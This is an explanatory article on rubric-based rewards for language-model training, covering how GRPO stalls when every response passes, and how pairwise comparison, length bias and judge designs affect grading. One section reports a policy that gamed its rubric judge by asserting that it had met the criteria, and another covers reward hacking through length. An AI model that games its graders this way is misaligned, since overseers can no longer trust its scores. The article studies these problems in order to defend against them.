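# Pairwise and comparative grading of responses that all pass a rubric

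## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what happens when every response passes

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the answer to a particular question. Developers of large language models use rubrics for questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice or legal strategy. A judge, either a person or another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the marks add up to a score. Developers can use the score to rank models on a benchmark or as the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

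Rubric-based rewards fail when every response to a question meets every criterion, because the scores are equal even though the responses may differ in quality. One solution is to have a judge compare two or more of the tied responses side by side, usually with the rubric in view, and pick the best. Comparison was a source of training rewards before rubrics were, and rubrics came into use partly to avoid its faults. It is easier to see how comparison helps, and what it risks, after following one rubric from the expert who writes it to the change it makes in a model.

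### From criteria to a score

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, published 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria written by professionals in the field. One question comes from a defence lawyer in New Hampshire. A police officer searched the client's house without a warrant, and the client recorded the officer on a smartphone. The officer arrested the client in the driveway, and an indictment for felony wiretapping followed because the video had sound. The lawyer wants the best strategy for fighting the charge before trial. Five of the criteria, in shortened form, are these:

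| The response ... | Weight |
|---|---|
| states that people have a constitutional right to record police working in public | 10 |
| argues for dismissal if the indictment pleads no knowing mental state | 9 |
| recognizes the state supreme court's holding that the charge requires a knowing intent to break the statute | 8 |
| infers that a driveway is often a place where anyone could see or overhear a conversation | 7 |
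| suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss | 3 |

The experts first chose a level of importance for each criterion and then a weight within that level. Points an answer fails without get weights of 8 to 10, refinements get 1 to 3, and faults get negative weights, down to −10. Every criterion tests one thing and has a yes-or-no answer, so that most readers can agree on it.

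Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such marks into a training reward with a weighted average:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. An answer to the New Hampshire lawyer that misses the third and fifth criteria scores (10 + 9 + 7) / 37, or about 0.70. For faults, Akyürek and colleagues subtract the negative weights in the numerator and leave them out of the denominator, while Gunjal and colleagues word each fault as something to avoid and give credit for avoiding it. Under both conventions, the maximum score is 1, which a response gets by meeting every positive criterion and committing none of the listed faults.

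The yes-or-no mark doesn't record how well a response meets a criterion. A memo that mentions the state supreme court's holding in passing gets the same eight points as a memo that builds a defence on it. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser scheme, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. That scheme did best in their experiments, and it can in principle separate two responses that meet every criterion. But the difference in ratings then comes from the judge's general impression, and nobody can trace it back to a criterion.

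Training requires so many judgments that the judge is in practice a language model, and "every response passes" means that every response passes according to that judge. Good judges are about as reliable as people at this task: in *PRBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with legal and financial experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance). Cheaper judges tend to be lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked several against the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused in 10.3% of its judgments on medical answers and 19.8% on scientific ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the figures were 37.1% and 31.0%, and it refused credit that the panel gave in fewer than 2% of cases.

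### How GRPO uses the score, and why a tie stops it

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on mathematical reasoning. The model in training is called the policy. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, commonly eight or sixteen, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then converts the scores R_i into advantages:

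A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training step makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. Because the advantage depends on how a response compares with its group, GRPO will reinforce an answer that scores 0.6 if the group's mean is lower and discourage the same answer if the mean is higher.

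Suppose the policy writes four answers to the wiretapping question, and take the five criteria above as the whole rubric.

| Response | Misses | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1.00 | +1.32 |
| B | the visit to the prosecutor (3) | 0.92 | +0.60 |
| C | the unpleaded mental state (9) | 0.76 | −0.84 |
| D | the right to record police (10) | 0.73 | −1.08 |

The update pushes the policy toward A and B and away from C and D, which is what the lawyer would want. Suppose that, later in training, all four answers meet all five criteria. Every score is 37/37 = 1, so the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0, and every advantage is 0/ε = 0. The judge has made twenty judgments, but the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Many versions of GRPO add a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point, and that term still acts, but it carries no information about the answers.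 Changing the weights would not help. *RuACT* (2026) shows in a derivation that a criterion with the same mark on every response adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes that amount whatever the weight.

The signal also stays at full size until every answer is perfect, then drops to zero. If three answers are perfect and the fourth misses only the three-point refinement, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. The advantages are the same if the fourth misses the ten-point criterion instead, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. One mistaken mark in an otherwise perfect group therefore produces a full-sized update in the wrong direction. GRPO would also magnify any small difference that a tie-breaking comparison put into the scores.

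### How often groups tie at the top

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, counted such groups in a training run on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions with weighted criteria. They first fine-tuned the policy on answers from a larger model that was given the rubrics, then trained it with GRPO on groups of eight responses, with the open model Qwen3-32B as judge. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of the groups. The rubric could no longer separate the responses in those groups, although other terms in the reward, such as a length penalty, still might.

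That figure is weak evidence about good answers, because by this point the policy had learned to claim that it had met the criteria. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution under a constraint, it wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that the response met the rubric, and the judge gave it 1.000. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the responses for similar claims. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text, and the mean score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. If all the groups with full credit had deserved it, they alone would have kept the mean above 0.41. Many of the ties were therefore among answers that had wrongly received full credit, and there would be little use in comparing eight such answers to find the best.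 High scores on these questions can be real, though. A second policy, which had learned in its first stage by matching the larger model's word probabilities on its own drafts, scored 0.894 before the same regrading and 0.889 after it.

Groups can also tie at the bottom, when every response fails, or in the middle, when responses miss different criteria but get the same total score. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a broad mixture of prompts and had the same model write the rubrics. Of 32,653 groups of eight responses, 24.5% had a standard deviation of exactly zero, which they call advantage collapse. Every response scored 0.8 or higher in 95.5% of the collapsed groups, and 0.2 or lower in only 2.2%. They conclude that collapse nearly always happens because every response now satisfies the rubric's criteria.

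The direction of that result is convincing, but the wording slightly overstates what was measured. A score of 0.8 is short of full credit, and the judge, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, gave each response one overall score under the rubric instead of marking each criterion separately. The claim that every response passed is therefore an inference from ties at high scores. High scores were also common throughout the run. In about 75% of all groups, tied or not, every response scored at least 0.8. For this policy and this judge, the data do rule out failure as a common cause of ties. They also show that the remaining signal weakened, since the average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 early in training to 0.064 at the end.

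Both percentages vary with the training setup. *RuACT* tracked individual criteria while the smaller Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. Across 122,768 observations, each of one criterion in one group of responses, every response met the criterion in 35.69% and no response met it in 25.19%. At least one criterion of each kind appeared in 75.06% of groups. A group with a criterion that no response meets cannot be all-pass, so at most a quarter of these groups could have been tied at full credit, and the real share was probably well below that. A small policy answering hard questions still has plenty of room to improve its rubric score. All-pass groups become common when the policy routinely meets every criterion, or when a lenient judge passes responses that don't.

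### Preference labels, and the case for replacing them

Before rubrics, the usual reward for open-ended tasks came from comparisons. An annotator read two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one, and that choice is a preference label. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a latent score r and sets the chance that A beats B at

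P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

A preference reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a single response and outputs r. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. The model can then score any response without a rubric or a second response to compare, and GRPO can use its output in place of R. Because the output is a continuous number, eight responses will almost never tie, so the model would still rank a group in which every response meets every criterion.

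A preference label records which response won but not why. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can improve its predictions by rewarding length, and a policy trained on its scores will then learn to write longer responses. Gunjal and colleagues wanted criteria instead because, they wrote, preference reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases, and also need many comparisons. A criterion about the right to record police gives no credit for length itself, and a developer who doubts a score can check the mark for each criterion.

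Gunjal and colleagues based their criticism of preference models on earlier studies and did not test it themselves. They compared rubrics with a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10 without one. Rubrics did better by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test. A policy trained on the scores of Skywork-RM-V2, a preference reward model, averaged 63.5 across eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, while a policy trained with their own evolving rubrics averaged 73.0. Yet on RewardBench2, a standard test of whether a scorer can pick out the better response, the reward model scored 86.4 and those rubrics, with their small judge, only 49.2, so being better at comparison evidently did not make a scorer more useful as a reward here.

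Criteria did not eliminate the influence of length either. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with a strong judge in training, judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained policy improved mostly in completeness, while its factual correctness and conciseness declined. Criteria that reward including specific content were associated with longer responses that packed in more claims, so a rubric made up largely of such criteria indirectly rewards length.

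When every response in a group passes, the rubric no longer provides even that much control, because the marks are identical and a judge comparing the responses has to choose on some other basis. The judge may favor a response for a real difference in quality, such as a deeper legal argument or the absence of an error that no criterion covers. The judge may also favor the length and polish that Gunjal and colleagues wanted to keep out of the reward, a danger that later experiments have measured. Which of these decides the comparison depends first on whether the tied responses differ enough in quality for a judge to notice.

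## How much quality difference comparison recovers from tied scores

Two responses can get the same score because the scale is too coarse, they meet a criterion to different degrees, they differ in something the rubric omits, or they are equally good. In the first three cases, there is a difference for a comparison to recover. But the reason for a tie can't be determined from the scores alone, and a judge asked to pick a winner will usually pick one even when the responses are equally good.

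### Four reasons for a tie

An overall rating from 1 to 10 is often too coarse to show small differences in quality. A judge that finds one legal memo slightly better than another may still give both a 9. Asking which memo is better recovers the difference. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which studies how agents can learn from comparisons alone, reports an extreme case. The stronger of its two judge models gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs tied. When the same model ranked the items in a group, only 2.7% of the pairs tied, and the rankings were more accurate than the scores.

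A checklist is coarse because it marks each criterion only yes or no. Suppose two memos on the New Hampshire wiretapping charge both get credit for covering the state supreme court's holding. A judge that reads them side by side can still compare how well they cover it, even if told to decide only by the rubric, because the difference falls under a listed criterion.

Those instructions can also make the judge miss the difference. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 100 pairs of answers to questions that require several linked facts. Both answers in a pair reached the correct result, but one omitted or weakened a necessary step and displayed citations. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. As the instructions to ignore citations and presentation became stricter, the model judges stopped rewarding citations but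 also began to declare ties where the humans saw a clear winner. The same judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a test with plain errors would not have exposed the problem. A two-step procedure worked better. A model first stripped the citations from both answers while keeping a record of their reasoning, and the judges then compared the records, choosing the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

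A rubric can also omit the thing that separates two responses. Suppose one of the memos advises the client to delete the video. No criterion covers destroying evidence, so the memo keeps its full score. A judge free to consider the whole memo would probably reject it, but a judge told to decide strictly by the rubric should call a tie. That restriction stops length and polish from affecting the verdict, but it also stops the judge from counting this error. Such omissions affect training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a policy trained with extra criteria drawn from comparisons did better than one trained with the fixed human rubric, even though the final test did not use the extra criteria.

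If the responses are equally good, a tie is the right answer and a forced choice adds only noise or bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare strong responses to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. Scored separately, the two sets of responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges picked winners anyway, and on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority. On half of the tasks, that figure was about 5% or less, so the judge nearly always chose the same response. Repetition averages out noise, but a stable verdict may reflect a stable bias instead of a real difference. In controlled tests with equally good responses, Zhao and colleagues found a consistent bias toward added citations. Comparison also isn't especially sensitive to tiny differences in quality. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, scoring, ranking and comparing all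 came close to chance on near-ties.

### What GPT-5 recovered from its own tied scores

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the quality difference between answers a coarse scale loses and how much comparison recovers. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Each prompt had four serious answers from Llama models and one deliberately bad one. GPT-5 gave every answer an overall score from 0 to 100. "Accuracy" here means agreement with reference scores that came with the data, which are also an imperfect measure of quality.

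The main outcome is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Q is the average reference score of the selected answers, which may be the judge's picks, random picks, or the actual best answers. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected reference score is 0.74, so recovery is zero. The same happens when a rubric passes every answer in a group.

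GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. As a result, 66.5% of the pairs of serious answers tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores. On 99% of the prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. Recovery was 21.0%, and GPT-5 identified the best of the four answers on 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice. A finer scale would probably not have helped, since GPT-5 left most of the existing one unused.

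Landesberg then asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing ties. The table compares those verdicts with the ones implied by GPT-5's separate scores for the same pairs.

| | From separate scores | From comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when there was a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with each tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
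| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The sample's 500 easy pairs, in which one answer was deliberately bad, raise the overall figures. The 3,662 pairs that tied by score although the reference preferred one answer are more relevant to tied rubrics. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was 78.5% accurate. Accuracy rose with the size of the gap, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. Comparison therefore recovered many differences that the judge's scores did not record. If the responses in an all-pass group are close in quality, as they may well be late in training, the figure for small gaps is the better guide, which means about one wrong verdict for every two right ones.

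Even when allowed to declare a tie, GPT-5 often chose between answers that the reference rated as equal. Roughly 520 pairs were tied both by GPT-5's scores and by the reference. The published rates also imply that GPT-5 named a winner in at least three-fifths of these pairs, even if every remaining "tie" verdict fell on them.

### Weaker results with four candidates

Training and selection usually involve more than two responses, and the evidence for comparison is mixed in that setting. On 3,741 prompts, Landesberg ranked the four serious answers by their wins in the available comparisons. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, and the top choice was right on 40.8% of prompts, up from 31.8%. Almost none of the prompts had comparisons for all six pairs, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

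When judges did compare all six pairs, comparison recovered less than scoring. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% by comparison and 26.2% by scoring on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8% on 40 prompts. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and the GPT-5 result is hard to reconcile with the main study, where the same model's scores recovered only 21.0%. The 40 prompts must have been unusually easy to score, or the set-up must have differed. Still, the results are a reason not to replace informative scores with comparisons. An all-pass group has no informative scores, so even a recovery of 12.3% would improve on the rubric, provided the errors did not all favor the same surface feature.

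A method can break most ties without making the choice of best answer much more accurate. On a subset of 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the top choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In another test, a statistical correction that accounted for response length also broke ties. It raised recovery by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five judges but lowered the accuracy of their pairwise verdicts by 3.7 points.

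The answers in the main study came from different models or from one model under different instructions, whereas GRPO compares several responses from a single policy. Landesberg tested the single-policy case in a pilot on 24 prompts, with four answers each from one Llama model. GPT-4.1-mini's scores tied in 69.4% of pairs and recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. Scoring can therefore do badly on such groups, but the pilot did not test whether comparison would do better.

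A larger uncertainty is that all these ties come from overall scores, not checklists. Two answers that both score 85 may differ in something a rubric would have caught, such as a missing step. In an all-pass group, the judge has already checked for every difference the rubric's author thought worth listing. The remaining differences are probably smaller on average, which would make 61.2% too optimistic a forecast. But if a lenient judge has passed a response that doesn't meet a criterion, comparing it with one that does may expose the mistake.

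### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using expert judges and expert-written rubrics. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and included drafting a reply brief and explaining a merger's terms to a client. Each task had its own rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, some of which deducted points for faults.

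To get responses whose order of quality did not depend on either method, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write them at three levels, excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The differences were deliberately modest. In a check before the study, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent response to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good to the intermediate in 67 of 100.

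Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. On one task, the lawyer scored a response from each level with the rubric. On the next, the lawyer saw all three pairs of responses and picked the better one in each, without a rubric or a tie option. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
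| Share of pairs in which the higher level won | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlation overstates how precise comparison is. To compute it, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task, ranked the three levels by average rubric score or by a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the comparisons, and checked each ranking against the intended order. Pooling can produce a nearly perfect ranking even when individual judgments are only modestly reliable. Each pair of levels on a task had 17 comparisons on average. If each lawyer independently favors the higher level with a probability of 0.67, a majority of 17 will favor it about 93% of the time. A training run with one verdict per pair doesn't get this benefit, so the win rates of 0.669 and 0.542 are more relevant to it. They differ by 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval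 from 6.7 to 18.6.

Pooling did not solve the rubric's problem, because even the average scores barely followed the intended order. Many criteria did not distinguish between the levels, and when Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria that award points, about three-quarters of the comparisons tied. Even between excellent and intermediate responses, the better one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The rubrics did address the right subjects, since 67 of 84 sampled criteria concerned one of the six qualities. But most of those were about completeness, and a criterion for whether a memo covers a point seldom measures how deep or nuanced the coverage is.

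The responses did not all pass the rubric. The lawyers' total scores covered much of the available range and did not generally cluster at the maximum, and in some of the individual ties, both responses failed the criterion. The study therefore shows that lawyers could see differences that a rubric measured poorly, but not how well they would distinguish between responses that had all received full marks.

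Eight language models repeated the exercise, and all of them recovered the intended order better by comparison than by rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons when comparing directly and 46.5% when scoring by rubric, with ties counted as half. For at least one model, the rubric's deductions were much of the problem. GPT-5.4 awarded excellent responses more points than intermediate ones but also deducted more from them for faults. Its average score was higher for the excellent level than for the intermediate one on 37% of tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. The lawyers' rubric scores changed little when Yang and colleagues removed the deductions, so deductions don't explain the human result.

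### How much of the preference followed length

Claude wrote more when asked for higher quality. In 99.3% of the pairs that the lawyers compared, the response from the higher level was also the longer one. Always choosing the longer response would have produced a win rate of 0.993, but the actual win rate was 0.669, so the lawyers were not simply choosing by length. They could still have favored longer responses, and Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test this.

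The researchers kept each excellent response and had Claude rewrite the lower-level response paired with it, so that it was now longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent response had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate response had about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 such comparisons, each matched to a pair they had judged before. Excellent responses won 43.7% of the new comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

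To divide the preference into parts, Yang and colleagues used a simple model in which L is the effect of being longer and Q is everything else that favors the excellent response:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving the equations gives about 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66% of it and other differences for about 34%. These estimates are rough because there were only twelve lawyers. The 95% confidence interval for the 34% share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%.

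The model assumes that being longer helps a response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. The second assumption is doubtful, because an intermediate memo with three times as many words may cover more issues, and a lawyer who prefers it may be right. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the 66% as a measure of bias, since good legal work often takes space to deal with exceptions and details. The rewriting could also have made a response worse by padding it. In the original data, the lawyers' preference for the higher level did not grow steadily with the difference in word count. It was 64.0% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% for the quarter with the largest.

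If the model is right, the excellent response would have won about 57% of comparisons between responses of equal length. That is not far above the rubric's 54.2% in the main study, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and longer responses may also get higher rubric scores. The lawyers' advantage over the rubric is therefore well established when responses differ in length, but it could be small at equal length.

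The intended order may also have been wrong. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience favored the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have put less value on the extra analysis that Claude produced when told to be excellent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the prompt is its only definition of quality.

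### Comparison in education, and the case against it

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a law of comparative judgment, which turns many paired choices into positions on a scale. Its use in assessment rests on the idea that people are better at telling two things apart than at giving either one a number. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, proposed judging students' work this way. He favored an adaptive version, in which earlier results determine the next pairs, and described its results as extremely reliable. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reviews later work, which found that adaptive pairing inflates the usual measure of reliability, and many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing.

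Reliable rankings take many comparisons. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analyzed 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*. Each piece of work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues analyzed 101 datasets from a wider range of fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons but gives each response only seven.

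Tied responses may need more comparisons than student essays do, because reliability depends on how much the items differ. The usual formula is

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

where SD is the standard deviation of the Bradley-Terry scores and MSE is their average squared error. In education studies the standard deviation is typically between 1.5 and 3.5. With a standard deviation of 2 and an error of 0.5, reliability is 0.88. If the items are so similar that the standard deviation is only 0.8, the same error gives 0.22. High reliability also doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, since judges who all favor longer essays will agree with one another.

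In *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, Nagl (2026) accepts that comparison is the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers by quality, but objects to drawing wider conclusions from *JudgmentBench*. Its prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers are often strong in one respect and weak in another, and nobody had validated its rubrics against graded answers. A bare preference also gives a student no reasons or feedback, and the resulting grade depends on the other answers being graded.

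Yang and colleagues partly answer the objection about quality levels. They generated responses with mixed profiles, such as excellent depth with intermediate precision, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. The response with the higher average level won 58% of the time by comparison and 45% by rubric, a difference similar to the main study's. No lawyers took part in that test. The objection about unstable grades matters for examinations but hardly at all for GRPO, which uses only differences within a group. The lack of reasons is a problem in both settings.

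Nagl also cites an experiment by Cope and colleagues with 205 student scripts from four American law school exams. GPT-5's grades tracked the professors' closely when it had their rubrics, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubrics did no better. Student scripts differ in which legal issues they discuss, and a rubric can measure that well without comparison. Responses that have all met the criteria no longer differ in that way, so the result does not rule out a benefit from comparing them.

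## Ways of putting the rubric into the comparison

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared memos without a rubric, so their preferences did not have to reflect any stated criteria. A developer who wants to separate tied responses by comparison, but keep some control over the grounds, can also show the judge the rubric. The judge can give one overall verdict with the whole rubric in view, give a verdict on each criterion for a program to combine, or write a new rubric for the two responses. This choice largely determines whether a difference the original rubric omits can change the result.

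In an invented example, two memos on the New Hampshire wiretapping charge both meet all five criteria. Memo A builds a careful defence on the state supreme court's holding, then advises the client to delete the video. Memo B covers the holding in two sentences, makes a slightly better argument for the right to record police, and tells the client to keep the video safe. B is the better memo, but the rubric does not cover the advice about the video.

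### One overall verdict

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses overall verdicts to train a model that writes research reports. GPT-4o first wrote five to seven criteria for each question and labelled each one critical, important or nice to have. In training, the judge receives the question, the labelled criteria and either two or four reports. It must pick one winner from two reports or two winners from four, with no ties and no explanation. The prompt also includes a general instruction to prefer accurate, complete and well-supported responses that directly answer the question.

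Going by the five criteria alone, a judge would probably pick memo A for its treatment of the holding. The general instruction lets the judge reject A for its advice about the video, but it also lets the judge prefer A because it looks more complete. The judge outputs a single number either way, so the developer can't tell what decided it. *Tournament-GRPO* includes a case study in which one research plan beat another, and attributes the result to the winner's coherence and the loser's clumsy wording. That explanation is plausible, but it came from the researchers, since the judge didn't give one.

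Moonshot AI's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (July 2025) describes a similar reward, with the model acting as its own judge. K2 compares pairs of responses using a mixture of rubrics: core ones about clarity and helpfulness, human-written ones for particular kinds of instruction, and prescriptive ones meant to prevent reward hacking. The prescriptive rubrics forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good, which is close to the trick that the policy in *OPD Before RL* learned. K2 may also weigh the rubrics against its own sense of quality, so differences the rubrics don't cover can count. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric to compare two programming attempts that both passed every test, with the judge deciding which shows better debugging and editing.

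An overall verdict also leaves the judge to combine the criteria implicitly. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python task on which the judge found six criteria tied and a seventh slightly in favour of answer A, but named B the overall winner.

### One verdict per criterion

Sun and colleagues give the adding up to a program. For each criterion, the judge reports whether A passes, whether B passes, and which of the two is better on that criterion, again with no tie. The program turns these answers into a number z. A difference in pass marks contributes 1 in favour of the response that passed, and the preference contributes another 0.25 in favour of the better one. The result is a weighted sum,

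F = Σ w_k z_k

and A wins if F is positive. When A passes a criterion, B fails it and the judge also prefers A on it, z is 1.25. When both pass, z can only be 0.25 or −0.25. In an all-pass pair, the pass marks therefore cancel everywhere and the verdict becomes a weighted vote on which response meets each criterion better.

For the memos, with the original rubric's weights, the vote looks like this:

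| Criterion | Weight | Better memo | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| right to record police | 10 | B | −2.50 |
| no knowing mental state pleaded | 9 | A | +2.25 |
| the state supreme court's holding | 8 | A | +2.00 |
| the driveway | 7 | neither | +1.75 or −1.75 |
| visit to the prosecutor | 3 | neither | +0.75 or −0.75 |

The three criteria on which the memos differ give A a lead of 1.75. The memos are equally good on the other two, but the judge still has to choose. If it happens to choose B both times, F falls to −0.75 and B wins, for a reason unrelated to the video. Otherwise A wins. The advice to delete the video has no row in the table, so it could affect the result only if the judge's low opinion of it influenced the verdicts on other criteria. A liking for length or polish could influence them in the same way.

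Such omissions cause errors. One user in Sun and colleagues' test data asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. The selected criteria covered bullet points and coherence but not whether the response had done the task, so they favoured a list of suggestions over the rewritten text the user had asked for.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the weights. Sun and colleagues learned theirs from tens of thousands of human preferences, and accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3% when they weighted every selected criterion equally. A developer who makes the final decision outside the judge still needs a good way to set the weights.

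*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge's direct preference with separate marks for each response on each criterion. Fixed rules, including caps such as a maximum score for an unsafe answer, combine the marks into a total. If the two totals are within a set margin, the program declares a tie, abstains or makes a forced choice, as the developer has specified. Pass-or-fail marks would produce a tie on every all-pass pair, so the method needs graded marks to separate those responses.

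### A rubric written for the pair

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge write the criteria after reading both responses. The prompt has five steps:

1. The judge analyses the question and what the user wants from it.
2. It lists the faults that no answer to this question may commit, such as safety risks, broken instructions and errors of fact.
3. It names one to five decisive differences between the responses and labels each one a veto, core, important or a highlight. The prompt warns against starting from an idea of what a good answer looks like.
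4. It writes criteria for this pair, drawing on those differences and on a general list of qualities.
5. It compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 if the first is clearly worse to 2 if it is clearly better. A veto counts as −100 or 100.

A program then takes the weighted average of the verdicts v_k:

s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

When comparing the memos, a careful judge would list the advice to delete the video as a veto in the third step and write a criterion for it in the fourth. Suppose the judge gives that criterion a weight of 10 and a verdict of −100 against A, and also prefers A's use of the holding (weight 8, verdict 2) and B's argument on the right to record (weight 5, verdict −1). The score is (−1000 + 16 − 5) / 23 = −43, so B wins. If the judge overlooks the advice, the score is 11/13, or about 0.85, and A wins.

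This design is the most open to differences outside the original rubric, including ones that shouldn't count. The general list of qualities includes visual structure, emotional support and vivid metaphors as well as accuracy. If A's only advantages were neat headings and a memorable last line, the judge could write a criterion for each. It could also form a preference and then write criteria to justify it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although looking for differences first should reduce the risk. A developer can read the criteria to see the stated reasons for a verdict, but those may not be the real reasons.

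Preference labels also influence the judge through the general list. Jia and colleagues improved the list by automated search, keeping the edits that made verdicts agree more often with about 2,000 human preferences. The judge never sees the label for the pair it is comparing. *EnGRICH* (2026) also withholds the labels while a model writes one to five decisive points about a pair, then uses those points to check another model's critique of the responses.

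Reading the responses before writing the criteria improved accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the full system with Qwen3-235B as judge picked the labelled best response 90.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 88.9% without the explicit search for differences, and to 86.2% when the criteria were written from the question alone. On a set of Chinese user preferences, the corresponding figures were 82.3%, 80.6% and 75.5%. Most of the benefit came from seeing both responses, and a smaller part from listing their differences.

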